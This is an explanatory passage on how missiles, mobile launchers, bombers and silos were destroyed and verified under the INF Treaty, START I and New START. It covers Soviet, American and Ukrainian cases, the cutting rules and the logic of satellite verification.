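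The owner had to burn or blow up any stage that still held fuel. It then had to crush, flatten, halve or blow up the nozzles, the casings, the interstage skirts (the rings between stages), the front section and the dispensing mechanism, which releases the warheads in flight. It could salvage any other part of the missile. It had to destroy the canister in a similar way, and if it chose to cut a one-piece canister into three, the end pieces had to be at least 1.5 metres long.

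Owners could remove the propellant early, but the American commentary states that the treaty did not permit non-destructive removal, which might have let them save the fuel for another missile. Both sides had declared that they bonded their solid fuel to the casing and did not use cartridges, which a crew could have slid out whole and put into another motor. An owner that wanted to empty a casing without burning it had to liquefy the fuel.

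The five countries then party to START I changed the procedure in Geneva on 8 May 1996, in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 36* (1996). The original text let the owner separate the stages before the inspection. The agreement let the owner also separate the dispensing mechanism and detach the nozzles and interstage skirts. A matching change to the list of parts to be destroyed clarified that detached nozzles and skirts still had to be crushed, cut or blown up. Owners could therefore do more of the dismantling on their own schedule and show inspectors a less complete missile, but they had to destroy the same parts as before.

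The two treaties differed most over test data. Under START I, a country could launch a mobile missile as an ordinary flight test, or fire its first stage on a stand, and then remove the missile from the count. The American commentary says that ground firings were necessary for research and to check the force's reliability. The INF Treaty had denied these benefits to anyone burning a Pershing, which supports the view that its ban on instruments was meant to prevent the collection of test data. START I used satellites and other national means to verify the flight tests, and its rules against denying the other side data from a missile applied throughout the flight. After a firing on a stand, the owner still had to destroy the remains in front of inspectors.

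The START I procedure covered only solid-fuel missiles. If either side had built a mobile missile with a liquid-fuel main engine, it could not have eliminated that missile until the two sides had agreed on a method.

### Smoke, soil and wind

Burning rocket motors in the open pollutes the air, which affected where and when the Americans could do it. Lajoie said that the United States brought all its Pershing and cruise missiles home for destruction because it did not want to create a possible environmental concern for its allies. It cut up Pershing launchers, which held no rocket fuel, in West Germany.

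At the Army depot near Pueblo, Colorado, the state health department allowed the Army to burn missile motors only when the wind blew from the west at four miles an hour or more, to disperse the exhaust and carry it away from the city. On the first day, in December 1988, the air was calm, and ten Soviet inspectors, 40 reporters and 60 official guests waited 25 minutes for the wind to pick up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). About 400 motors were due to burn there, so the wind requirement must have regularly constrained the schedule, though apparently not seriously, since the Army met the treaty's deadline.

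Evidence on the Soviet side is much thinner. Before the treaty was in force, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (April 1988) relayed a report by Red Star, the Soviet defence ministry's newspaper, that air and soil tests after the explosion of six SS-12s in Kazakhstan had shown no release of harmful substances. That may be true, but the claim came from the newspaper of the ministry that had set off the explosions.

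## Cutting up launchers and transport vehicles

Unlike a burned-out rocket motor, which is scrap metal, the vehicle that carried the missile is a heavy off-road truck that can still haul timber or carry a crane. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its trucks, so both treaties required it to remove the parts that made a truck a launcher but let it keep most of the rest. According to the American commentary on START I, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, this freedom came from a Soviet wish to reuse military equipment for "economically productive purposes". Although a usable truck survived, the treaties classed the process as elimination, not conversion, because the vehicle no longer counted under them at all.

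Soviet crews cut up most of the launchers far from where they blew up the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* lists Sarny, in Ukraine, as the site for SS-20 launchers and Stan'kovo, in Byelorussia, as the site for SS-12 and SS-23 launchers. Explosions need an empty test range, but a crew with cutting torches can work at an ordinary army base. According to the Federation's *Routine Closeout Inspections*, a train carrying 14 launchers and four transporter vehicles left the SS-12 base at Novosysoyevka, near the Pacific, on 1 July 1988 for Stan'kovo, at the other end of the country.

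### The SS-20 launcher, step by step

An SS-20 launcher carried its missile lying flat, raised it upright and fired it. The treaty calls the machinery that held and raised the missile the erector-launcher mechanism. Levelling supports, which work like the legs of a mobile crane, kept the truck steady. Under the INF elimination protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet crew had to do six things while American inspectors watched:

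1. Remove the erector-launcher mechanism from the chassis.
2. Cut every component of that mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from assembly joints.
3. Remove the launch support equipment, including the instrument compartments on the outside of the vehicle.
4. Cut off the mountings that had attached the erector and the levelling supports to the chassis.
5. Cut the levelling supports into two roughly equal pieces, again away from assembly joints.
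6. Cut off at least 0.78 metres of the chassis behind the rear axle.

The crew had to cut up the erector and the supports but only had to remove the launch equipment. Anyone rebuilding the launcher would therefore still have had the electronics, but would have needed a new erector, new supports and something to mount them on.

Cutting 0.78 metres off the rear of the truck presumably removed the part where the erector was hinged. A photograph in the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, shows Soviet soldiers at Sarny removing this section, and the caption calls it the trunnion block. A trunnion is a pivot on which something heavy tilts. The rule for training launchers supports this reading, because the protocol required only one cut on them, through the chassis at the same place as on a real launcher. That would have been an odd cut to choose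 if it only shortened the vehicle.

The Soviet Union also had to eliminate the transporter vehicles, which moved and loaded missiles but did not fire them. Crews removed the loading machinery and cut it in half, cut off its mountings, cut up the levelling supports and cut a section off the chassis. For each missile type, the protocol set the same length for this section on the transporter as on the launcher, which suggests that the two used much the same chassis. In that case, an untouched transporter would have been a good starting point for building a new launcher.

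The older SS-4 was launched from a fixed stand, and its vehicles needed less cutting. Crews had to cut the stand's components in half. They also had to cut the jib, supports and raising mechanism off the separate erector vehicle, then cut the jib and supports in half. From the transporter they had to cut only the fittings that had held the missile and the erector mechanism, and the supports used for raising the missile onto the stand. They did not have to shorten the transporter. This makes sense if shortening was meant to stop an owner from turning a truck into a launcher, since the SS-4 was never fired from a truck.

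### Soviet trucks and American trailers

The cut to the chassis varied from one vehicle to another.

| Launcher | Treaty | Required cut to the chassis |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | INF | At least 0.78 m off the rear |
| SS-23 | INF | At least 0.85 m off the rear |
| SS-12 | INF | At least 1.10 m off the rear |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise) | INF | A cut no more than 0.70 m behind the rear axle |
| Pershing IA, Pershing II, BGM-109G (cruise) | INF | Two roughly equal pieces |
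| Self-propelled road launcher | START I | At least 0.78 m off the rear, with the removed piece then halved |
| Trailer launcher | START I | Two roughly equal pieces |
| Rail launcher | START I | Railcar in two roughly equal pieces |

The protocol does not explain why the lengths differ, but they probably reflect where the erector sat on each vehicle and how far the frame extended past the last axle. The protocol limited how much frame could remain behind the axle on the SSC-X-4, and set a minimum length to remove from the other Soviet launchers. For the SS-23, crews also had to take off the covers that protected the missile from the weather and cut each in two.

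The United States had to cut its Pershing II and cruise missile launchers in half. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), it had proposed this itself, but for the Soviet SS-20 it accepted "other procedures for rendering it inoperable as a launcher". The United States therefore accepted a stricter rule for its own launchers than for the SS-20.

This probably cost the United States little. The Pershing II launcher was a trailer with no engine, and once the launching gear is removed, a trailer is worth much less than a truck. START I later made the same distinction for both countries, letting them keep a self-propelled chassis but requiring them to cut a trailer in half.

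According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany*, Army engineers at Hausen used acetylene torches to cut up the first nine Pershing II launchers, which had cost $830,000 each, for scrap. According to the newspaper's *U.S. Begins Cruise Missile Destruction*, the first batch that the Air Force set out to saw up at Davis-Monthan included seven launchers and 41 cruise missiles.

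Soviet crews finished destroying the SS-20 launchers and transporters at Sarny on 28 May 1991, about two weeks after the last missiles were destroyed and four days before the INF treaty's deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Why the cuts had to avoid the joints

If the treaty had allowed a crew to separate an erector at a bolted assembly joint, the crew could have shown the inspectors two pieces of equal size, waited for the inspectors to leave, and bolted the pieces back together with ordinary tools. The two faces would already fit and the holes would line up. The erector would be as strong as before, because it was designed to come apart there.

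Cutting through a solid beam, by contrast, destroys material that was carrying the load and leaves two ends with nothing to hold them together. To repair the beam, a workshop has to line up the ends, weld them and probably add plates across the break. It then has to make sure that the repair will hold while the erector lifts a missile weighing tens of tonnes. The White House gave this as the reason for the rule, claiming only that cuts away from the joints made it "substantially more difficult" to put the parts back together.

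The rule also makes the inspector's job easier. Unbolting a part leaves a clean face with a row of holes, while cutting it leaves a rough edge where there should be solid metal. An inspector can tell the two apart without engineering drawings or an explanation of how the launcher worked, which the owner would not have wanted to give. If someone repairs a cut beam, a later inspector can find the weld or patch.

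The same reasoning applied to launch canisters under START I. An owner that chose to cut up a canister made of several segments had to cut each segment in two away from the joints, because segments that were merely separated could easily be reassembled.

In 2016 the Washington Free Beacon's *Russians Violating New START Arms Treaty* reported that American inspectors at a Russian missile base had found critical components of SS-25s unbolted instead of cut. The evidence is thin. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, relied on unnamed American officials. The State Department refused to discuss the matter, citing the treaty's secrecy rules, but said both sides were still carrying out the treaty "in a businesslike manner". If the report is accurate, however, the inspectors could tell from the remains that the parts had not been cut, without having watched the work.

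### What START I changed

The INF protocol prohibited cutting the erector and the levelling supports at their assembly joints, but it did not apply this rule to the cut that shortened a Soviet chassis. The crew could leave the removed piece whole, and the protocol did not forbid reattaching it.

START I dealt with both gaps. Its conversion and elimination protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the owner of a self-propelled launcher to cut at least 0.78 metres from the chassis behind the rear axle, the same length as for the SS-20, and then cut the removed piece into two roughly equal parts. It also banned mounting, welding or otherwise attaching anything that made the shortened chassis longer. The owner had to cut off each mounting and then cut it in half away from any assembly joint, whereas the INF Treaty only required cutting the mountings off.

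Each addition seems to block a way of rebuilding a launcher. Two halves of a rear section are harder to weld back onto a truck than an intact one. An owner could weld an intact mounting onto the same truck or a different one, and then attach a new erector. Halving the old rear section would not stop an owner from making a new one, but the ban on lengthening the chassis rules out adding it. The ban also kept the frame short, so an inspector could check the elimination years later with a tape measure.

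The American commentary confirms the main part of this. It says the ban on reattachment arose because, after eliminating SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty, "the Soviets welded sections back on some vehicles". It does not explain why the removed pieces and the mountings had to be halved, so the reasons given here for halving them are still inferences, though fairly safe ones.

The commentary gives no motive for the welding either. The Soviet Union may simply have wanted longer trucks for civilian work. The INF protocol was meant to prevent restoration for banned purposes, and a lengthened truck without an erector or mountings could not launch anything, so this was probably not a violation. But it showed that the rear cut was fairly easy to reverse, and an American who later found a full-length SS-23 truck could no longer tell from its length whether a crew had eliminated it.

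This mattered more under START I than it had under the INF Treaty. Once the SS-23 was banned, a rebuilt launcher would have had no legal missile to fire. Under START I the Soviet Union kept mobile missiles such as the SS-25, so a rebuilt launcher could have given it capacity above the limit. A country that legally makes launchers can also make spare erectors, so destroying the old erector protects less than it did under a ban, and the condition of the chassis matters more.

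In other respects START I was looser. The INF Treaty required crews to cut every component of the erector mechanism in half, but START I required this only for the framework that held and raised the missile. Its text also required crews to remove the levelling supports but not to cut them up, although the commentary lists the supports among the parts to be destroyed. The commentary adds that owners could salvage anything the treaty did not specifically require them to destroy, including the launch support equipment. The negotiators seem to have learned from the INF eliminations which cuts mattered and dropped some of the others.

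START I required training launchers to go through the full procedure in front of inspectors. The INF Treaty was more lenient, as it was with training missiles, and let an owner make the single chassis cut without inspectors present.

It was also stricter about missiles launched from trains. The owner had to remove the erector, halve its framework, take off the launch equipment and then cut the railcar in two, which the commentary says made it useless. The commentary contrasts this with the road vehicle, whose chassis the owner could salvage, but does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a railcar is worth less than a specialised heavy truck, so the Soviet side lost less by destroying it.

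### Where the trucks went

The Soviet Union tried to sell its surplus equipment. In December 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a sale of support equipment from the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, held in an exhibition hall in Moscow's Sokolniki Park. Prices started at $1.85 for a roll of cable, and the largest item, a 12-wheel "MAZ547-B" truck, was priced at $49,600. A spokesman said the organisers wanted to learn how the national economy could use the equipment.

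The truck was almost certainly the same model that carried the SS-20, which the Soviets called the Pioneer. MZKT's *Chassis for the Pioner* says that the company built the MAZ-547V for an improved version of the missile, and the newspaper's "B" is probably the Cyrillic letter that English writers usually render as V. The matching model does not prove that this truck had once been a launcher, since it could equally have been a transporter or a spare chassis that had never carried a missile.

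There was some civilian demand for vehicles of this kind. Curbside Classic's *Global Truck History*, an enthusiasts' account, describes the MAZ-7919, a 12-wheel-drive missile transporter chassis that the factory turned into a civilian truck in 1988. It had a payload of just over 50 tonnes. More than 20 years after the fall of the Berlin Wall, the trade journalist Weatherley found the Minsk plant offering chassis for cranes and emergency vehicles, along with timber and oilfield trucks. Those vehicles came from the factory, however, and it is unclear how many former launchers civilians bought.

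## Bombers cut apart and left in view of satellites

START I let a country keep a working truck from an eliminated launcher, but an eliminated bomber was reduced to scrap. The INF Treaty had not covered bombers, so negotiators had to write a new procedure, which relied more on satellites than the rules for mobile missiles and launchers did.

### The order of the cuts

START I's conversion and elimination protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, specified how a bomber had to be destroyed. The owner could first remove the engines and any equipment that was not part of the airframe, the aircraft's basic structure, but had to leave whatever inspectors would need to identify the bomber. A crew then cut the tail section off the fuselage, at which point the bomber stopped counting under the treaty. The crew then had 60 days to separate the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage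 in two, in the area where the wings were attached. The remains then had to stay on display at the site for 90 days.

Both cuts through the fuselage had to be at places that were "obviously not an assembly joint". The rules for mobile launchers contain the same restriction without the word "obviously". Inspectors watched crews cut up launchers, but an analyst might have only a satellite photograph of a bomber, so the negotiators probably wanted cuts that would be unmistakable in a photograph.

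The rule for the wings was much looser. A crew could take them off "at any location by any method", including by unbolting them where the factory had attached them. But undamaged wings were of little use, because the last cut went through the part of the fuselage that had held them. To fly the bomber again, someone would have had to rebuild that section, one of the most heavily loaded in the airframe.

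A bomber stopped counting toward its owner's treaty total at the first cut, whereas a mobile missile counted until its owner had finished destroying it. This was a reasonable concession, since a bomber without a tail cannot fly, but it let the owner lower its total before the other side had checked the cut by satellite or inspection.

According to the American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty also had no procedure for eliminating a heavy bomber without a tail, just as it had none for a liquid-fuel mobile missile. The obvious example of a tailless bomber was the American B-2, a flying wing.

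### When inspectors could come

The other side could inspect the elimination of each bomber once. For most bombers, it could send inspectors only after the crew had finished, but it could send them at the start instead if the bomber was equipped to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The inspectors made the observations and measurements needed to confirm the bomber's type and its category, which depended on the weapons it could carry.

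A bomber's category mattered because START I counted more warheads for a bomber with long-range cruise missiles than for one with only bombs or short-range missiles. A country that destroyed an ordinary bomber but declared it a cruise missile carrier would have subtracted too many warheads from its total. The treaty allowed inspectors to see these bombers before the cutting, probably because much of the evidence of their category was in the weapons bays and external attachment points, which are easier to examine on a whole aircraft than in wreckage.

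An inspection at the end also cut short the display period, because the owner could clear the remains away once inspectors had confirmed that the elimination was complete. If inspectors came only at the start and watched the crew cut off the bomber's tail, the remains still had to lie in the open for 90 days after the crew had finished.

### A blade dropped from a crane

The B-52 had been the main American nuclear bomber for more than 30 years. By the early 1990s, hundreds of older models stood in the desert at Davis-Monthan, the Arizona base where the Air Force had sawed up its cruise missiles. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history* records that on 24 June 1993 officials authorised the destruction of 365 of them to comply with START I. Work began that August.

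The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Air Force Turns B-52 Bombers Into Scrap Metal* describes a day of this work in September 1994. Preparing each aircraft took about 300 hours. Workers stripped out the engines and other reusable parts and removed hazardous fluids and sources of radiation. A 120-foot (37-metre) crane then dropped a 13,000-pound (about six-tonne) steel blade some 80 feet onto the aircraft. The first drop on one of that day's two bombers went through the tail section and severed the fuselage.

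The crew usually finished an aircraft within a day of the first cut, although START I allowed 60 days. Most of the 300 hours went on salvage and safety rather than on the destruction that the treaty required. The treaty let the owner strip a bomber before cutting it up but did not require it.

According to Kirtland's account, the blade cut each bomber four times, severing the wings and leaving the fuselage in three pieces. The Los Angeles Times counted seven drops on one aircraft, with the same result. Both counts are probably right, because four cuts are enough to produce those five pieces, and some cuts on that aircraft must have taken more than one drop.

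According to a caption in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force destroyed a total of 350 bombers under START II. The number may be rounded, and the caption must name the wrong treaty, because START II never took effect.

By September 1994 the Air Force had destroyed 177 of the 365 bombers and was cutting up three a week. START I was not yet in force, partly because Ukraine had not ratified it, and would not take effect until 5 December. Until then, the treaty did not oblige the Air Force to destroy the bombers or allow Russia to demand inspections. The Air Force still left the wreckage out for satellites, which were Russia's main means of checking.

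The United States gave up little by starting early. The Los Angeles Times described many of the aircraft as obsolete and due for scrapping with or without a treaty, while newer B-52s that could launch cruise missiles stayed in service.

### How long is long enough

At three bombers a week, leaving each wreck on display for the minimum of 90 days (just under 13 weeks) would put about 39 on view at any one time. The Los Angeles Times, however, reported more than 100 lying in heaps on the desert floor. Accumulating 100 wrecks at three a week would have taken about 33 weeks, so the oldest had probably been there for nearly eight months. The Air Force evidently did not hurry to clear the remains away, which gave satellites more time to observe them.

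Whether 90 days is long enough depends on how often a satellite gets a usable picture. Suppose each pass over the site has a chance p of producing one, allowing for cloud and for other demands on the satellite. If the passes are independent, the chance that n passes in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one usable image is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If we assume that p is 0.3 and that the satellite passes every three days, a 90-day display allows 30 passes. The chance that all of them fail is 0.7^30, or about one in 44,000, so the chance of at least one usable image is over 99.99 per cent. A ten-day display allows only three passes, which reduces the chance of at least one usable image to about 66 per cent. The table shows how these results change with p.

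| Chance of a usable image on each pass | 10 days (3 passes) | 60 days (20 passes) | 90 days (30 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A long display lets the other side be fairly confident of getting a picture even if its satellites are poor or the weather is bad. If a satellite passes every three days and one pass in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one picture is 96 per cent over 90 days and about one in four over ten days.

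The weakest assumption is that the passes are independent, since bad weather tends to last. Suppose instead that the weather came in ten-day spells, each with a 0.3 chance of being clear enough for a picture. A 90-day display would then give nine independent chances instead of 30, and the chance of at least one clear picture would fall to 96 per cent. A ten-day display would give only one chance, so 70 per cent of the time there would be no clear picture. Weather was less of a problem for Russian analysts looking at southern Arizona than for American analysts looking at a Soviet-built airfield in winter.

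One picture can also cover every wreck at a site. As long as each bomber lay in the open for 90 days, Russia needed only one clear image of Davis-Monthan every 90 days to see all 365 at least once. If each bomber had been displayed for only ten days, Russian satellites would have missed about 125 of them on average, under the original assumptions of p = 0.3 and a pass every three days.

Satellites could photograph the wreckage and also the 188 intact B-52s still to be cut up, which stood in lines on the same desert. Analysts could therefore check that the number of intact bombers fell as the wreckage increased. This mattered because an owner could try to pass off an old wreck as a new elimination, perhaps by moving it. The check would have been much harder if the Air Force had kept the intact bombers in hangars and brought out only the pieces.

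### A single cut under New START

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls the treaty's rules for conversion and elimination "far less demanding than those in the original START Treaty". For bombers, the difference is clearest in what happened to 39 B-52Gs at Davis-Monthan. The Air Force had begun retiring the G model there in 1990, but these 39 still counted as "deployed" heavy bombers under New START.

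The treaty offered several ways to stop a bomber from counting. Air Force officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they planned to cut the tail section from the fuselage, again at a place that was "obviously not an assembly joint". They did not need to remove the wings or cut through the wing attachment. The work was slower than in 1994. The magazine's *Boneyard B-52G Fleet Shrinks* reports that the number of B-52Gs that still counted fell from 30 to 24 in six months, about one a month.

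The Air Force cut the last of the 39 B-52s on 19 December 2013. Slavin's *AMARG cuts final B-52* reports that workers cut along a marked line around the fuselage with a saw similar to a firefighter's rescue saw. The commander of the storage centre told the audience that a "clunk" as the tail came away would mean the aircraft no longer counted under the treaty. NPR's *Once A Mighty Bomber, A B-52 Meets Its End In The Desert* notes that this bomber had not flown for more than 20 years. The eliminations therefore reduced the American total by 39 without taking any working bombers out of service.

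The guillotine left an obvious wreck, but a saw makes a narrow cut that a satellite camera could easily miss if the tail stayed where it was. A caption to the U.S. Air Force's *The final elimination of a B-52G* (2013) explains that workers lifted the tail onto a specially made cradle, turned 30 degrees off the aircraft's centre line and at least six feet (1.8 metres) from the fuselage, so that Russia could verify the elimination by satellite. The gap is easier to see than a saw cut, and the angle prevents an analyst from mistaking the two pieces for one aircraft with a shadow or a stripe of paint across it.

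Under New START, the aircraft had to stay in place for 60 days, according to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base's *The final elimination of a B-52G* (2013). START I required 90 days of display, and the 60-day limit in its protocol was the time allowed to finish the cutting. In the calculation above, with p = 0.3 and a pass every three days, a 60-day display still gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a usable image.

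The single cut leaves more to rebuild from, because the wings, their attachment and most of the fuselage remain in one piece. In principle, a workshop could splice the tail back on without working on the part of the airframe that START I required crews to cut. It would still have to restore the structure where the tail was cut off and reconnect everything that ran into the tail, on an aircraft more than 50 years old.

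The United States had little reason to restore the cut bombers. When the last B-52G lost its tail, 97 B-52Gs that the Air Force had "surgically cut" under the two treaties were still in storage at Davis-Monthan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The base also held 13 newer B-52Hs intact, and an air force that wanted more bombers quickly would surely start with those. A lighter cut seems acceptable here because the United States had better aircraft to bring back, and because the cut ones stayed in the open well beyond 60 days, where satellite images could still show that their tails were off.

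### The bombers left in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, 44 of its heavy bombers were at bases in Ukraine: 19 supersonic Tu-160s and 25 older Tu-95s. Ukraine became a party to START I and had until December 2001 to finish eliminating its long-range weapons. By 1998 only about one in four of the bombers could still take off, according to the Kyiv Post, but the defence ministry had been looking for ways to comply without scrapping them.

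On 28 September 1998 a Pentagon delegation went to the Pryluky air base to see Ukraine destroy its first Tu-160. Instead, mechanics carefully took out an engine and some electronic components. The newspaper attributed the failure to a dispute between the air force and the rocket forces over which would own the 200 tons of spare parts and scrap.

The second attempt, on 16 November, went better. Richard Lugar, the American senator who had helped to create the programme paying for the work, led a delegation to watch. The crew removed the classified equipment, then severed the tail with what appeared to be plasma cutters and ordinary torches. "No way that thing is going to fly again," a Western witness told the Kyiv Post. The defence ministry kept reporters out, and a spokesman threatened any journalist found at the airfield with arrest. Another spokesman could not say whether the crew had cut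 off the wings, but the bomber had already dropped out of the START I count when the tail came off.

NTI's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning and Transfer Chronology* (2005) quotes a ministry spokesman calling the November cutting "just a test of the technology" and denying that Ukraine had begun the planned destruction. The chronology also says the process involved cutting each aircraft into four parts. The cuts required by START I would normally produce five, so the description is probably loose.

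Ukraine dismantled its last Tu-160 at Pryluky on 2 February 2001. The aircraft had already lost its tail, and a crew had gutted its hull, before the official ceremony began. According to an Associated Press report in the Kyiv Post, shears on an excavator then took about 25 minutes to cut the nose along lines that Ukrainian and American experts had specified, so that nobody could rebuild the aircraft. The American company Raytheon did the cutting while American defence officials watched. The United States had much better evidence than a satellite photograph because its own experts had helped choose where to cut.

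The last Tu-95 followed on 17 May at Uzyn, near Kyiv. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers* reports that Ukraine had by then destroyed 11 Tu-160s and 27 Tu-95s, 38 in all. NTI gives the same total but describes the bombers as "dismantled or converted", and its chronology mentions four that Ukraine kept, two for a museum in Poltava and two as environmental reconnaissance aircraft. Allowing for these four, and for five Tu-95s that belonged to Russia, the reports are consistent.

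| | Tu-160 | Tu-95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited by Ukraine | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Russian aircraft held in Ukraine | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Transferred to Russia | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Sent to a museum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Converted for environmental reconnaissance | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cut up** | **10** | **24** | **34** |

One NTI entry divides the original 44 bombers differently, into 15 Tu-160s and 29 Tu-95s. That cannot be right if Russia received eight Tu-160s and Ukraine cut up ten, since those alone total 18.

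The five Russian Tu-95s had gone to a repair plant at Bila Tserkva in 1992 and 1993. Ukraine impounded them when Russia failed to pay the $14 million repair bill, and in May 2000 it decided to scrap them. Russia protested that the aircraft were its property, though NTI later says they were destroyed under an agreement with Russia. By December 2000, American observers had confirmed that all five were destroyed.

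In 1999 Ukraine also hoped to sell three Tu-160s for $20 million to an American company that wanted to launch satellites from them. Russia objected that START I did not allow such a conversion, and Ukraine said it would try to have the treaty amended. The sale evidently fell through, since the table accounts for every Tu-160.

The United States also helped Ukraine scrap its Tu-22Ms, medium-range bombers that START I did not cover. A spokesman for the American agency responsible told the Arms Control Association that scrapping them was "advantageous" to the United States, given what the aircraft could do. Crews cut up one Tu-22M alongside the last Tu-160 at the February 2001 ceremony.

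Ukraine transferred the 11 bombers to Russia in 1999 and 2000 in exchange for the cancellation of $285 million of its natural gas debt. START I would have required Ukraine to eliminate these bombers too if it had kept them, but Russia could legally keep heavy bombers within the treaty's limits. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that Russia now uses them to bomb Ukraine.

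## Silos, submarine tubes and shelters destroyed in place

A missile silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground, so its owner has to destroy it in place, whereas a bomber can be flown to the yard where it will be cut up. START I did not give the other side the right to send inspectors to watch silos being destroyed. According to the American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, this was because satellites could monitor the work.

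### The silo procedure

Under START I's elimination protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, an owner had to destroy a silo in this order:

1. Give 30 days' notice.
2. Move all missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away.
3. Open or remove the silo door, which started a 180-day limit for finishing the work.
4. Get rid of the door, then destroy the headworks (the structure at the top of the shaft) and the silo itself, either by digging to at least eight metres or by blasting to at least six.
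5. Leave the hole unfilled for another 90 days.

The advance notice had to give the silo's location, the planned date and the method, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. The owner then had to report when the work had begun. Analysts therefore knew where to point a satellite and, from the method, whether the hole should be six or eight metres deep.

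The 1,000-metre rule was meant to reduce uncertainty in satellite monitoring. An analyst who saw a missile container beside an open silo could not easily tell whether the crew was emptying the silo or loading it. Training silos were exempt because they could hold only training models. There was also no minimum depth for destroying them, because they usually stood close to buildings, where a deep blast would have been dangerous.

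The two countries had tried a different approach under their Interim Agreement of 1972, which capped missile launchers but let each side build new submarine launchers if it dismantled old ones. The agreed procedures, which appear in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), listed the parts of a silo that a crew had to dismantle or destroy, including the door, its rails, the exhaust ducts and the launch tube, but did not specify a depth. The crew had to take the dismantled parts away and leave the silo open for six months.

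The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) describes the Soviet Union's dismantling of old launchers, as shown in American satellite imagery. The Soviet Union was due to finish dismantling 51 launchers by 1 March 1976 but had finished only eight. It admitted missing the deadline and promised to catch up by June. In late September it claimed 61 complete. A month later the CIA judged that at least 39 were fully dismantled and another 20 were essentially finished, except for equipment and dismantled parts still at the sites. The two governments therefore nearly agreed on how many launchers were out of use, and differed mainly over whether the sites had been cleared.

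START I seems to have drawn on this experience. It required owners to move missiles and equipment a specified distance away before destruction began. It also dropped most of the list of parts to be destroyed and required a hole of a stated depth instead.

### Why depth, and how to judge it from above

The 1974 procedures required any method of dismantling a launcher to meet two conditions. Satellites had to be able to detect an attempt to bring the launcher back into use, and restoring it could not take "substantially less than the time required for new construction".

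Neither START I nor the American commentary explains why this depth was chosen, but the depth fits that standard well. A crew can replace a door or patch a damaged rim fairly quickly. If the top eight metres of the shaft are gone, the owner has to dig out the surrounding ground, build a new reinforced wall up from what remains and fit new headworks. From above, this work would look much like building a new silo. A depth rule also works for any silo design, so neither side had to give the other its drawings.

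Blasting probably needed less depth than digging because an explosion also cracks the concrete below the visible hole, while an excavator leaves it sound.

The treaty did not say how analysts should measure depth from a photograph. One ordinary method uses shadows. If the sun stands at an angle *e* above the horizon and a steep wall casts a shadow of length *s* across the level floor of the hole, the depth is:

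depth = *s* × tan *e*

With the sun at 30 degrees, an eight-metre wall casts a shadow of 13.9 metres and a six-metre wall one of 10.4 metres. A one-metre error in measuring the shadow changes the estimated depth by about 0.6 metres. An analyst could therefore easily tell an eight-metre hole from a three-metre one, but might not be able to prove that a hole was a few centimetres too shallow.

Analysts can't measure a hole's depth from its shadow if the hole is narrower than the shadow or if its sides slope gently, as they may after owners smooth them for safety, which START I allowed. In either case, analysts can compare two photographs taken from different angles. The floor of a hole eight metres deep shifts by about 4.6 metres relative to the rim between a photograph taken from directly overhead and one taken 30 degrees off the vertical.

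With either method, the protocol let the owner fill the remaining shaft up to the bottom of the hole, so satellite images could not show how much of the lower silo was intact. This matters fairly little if rebuilding the top of the silo takes almost as long as building a new one.

### Ranchers and wells in South Dakota

Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota had 150 silos for the Minuteman II, an intercontinental missile. The National Park Service's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Disarmament of Minuteman II (1990s)* records that the Air Force removed the first missile on 3 December 1991 and the last in April 1994. The Air Force proposed to implode the silos to a depth of six metres, the cheaper of the treaty's two methods. Many local ranchers wanted it to excavate them to eight metres instead, because they feared the blasts would damage their wells.

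The Air Force went ahead with the implosions despite the ranchers' objections. It set limits on vibration and noise, cited studies showing that the wells would survive, and had its contractor demonstrate the method at two sites. The first implosion was uneventful, and many landowners later pushed the button for the silo next to their land. The last silo, Kilo-06, was imploded on 13 September 1996.

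The ranchers' association also suggested keeping the silos to store grain or water, but the treaty did not allow it. Unlike the stripped trucks that START I let owners keep, an intact silo would have been usable as a launcher again once emptied.

After the 90-day wait, crews capped the silos with concrete and spread gravel on top, according to the National Park Service. At Ellsworth they had filled the shafts with rubble and buried the silo doors. Landowners could buy the sites but could not drill wells or dig deeper than two feet (0.6 metres).

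The first American silo implosion took place on 8 December 1993, a year before START I took effect, and the last for a Minuteman II on 15 December 1997, in Missouri, according to *Last Minuteman II missile silo imploded* (Poole, 1997). The Air Force converted 150 of the 450 Minuteman II silos, those at Malmstrom in Montana, to hold the newer Minuteman III. The National Park Service's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991* describes this conversion but also suggests at one point, mistakenly, that the treaty led to the destruction of nearly all 450.

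### Silo 110 at Pervomaysk

In the autumn of 1995 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, helped his American counterpart, William Perry, blow up a Minuteman II silo in Missouri, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Grachev, Perry Blow Up US Nuclear Silo*. Grachev was there as a courtesy, since START gave neither country the right to attend such a demolition.

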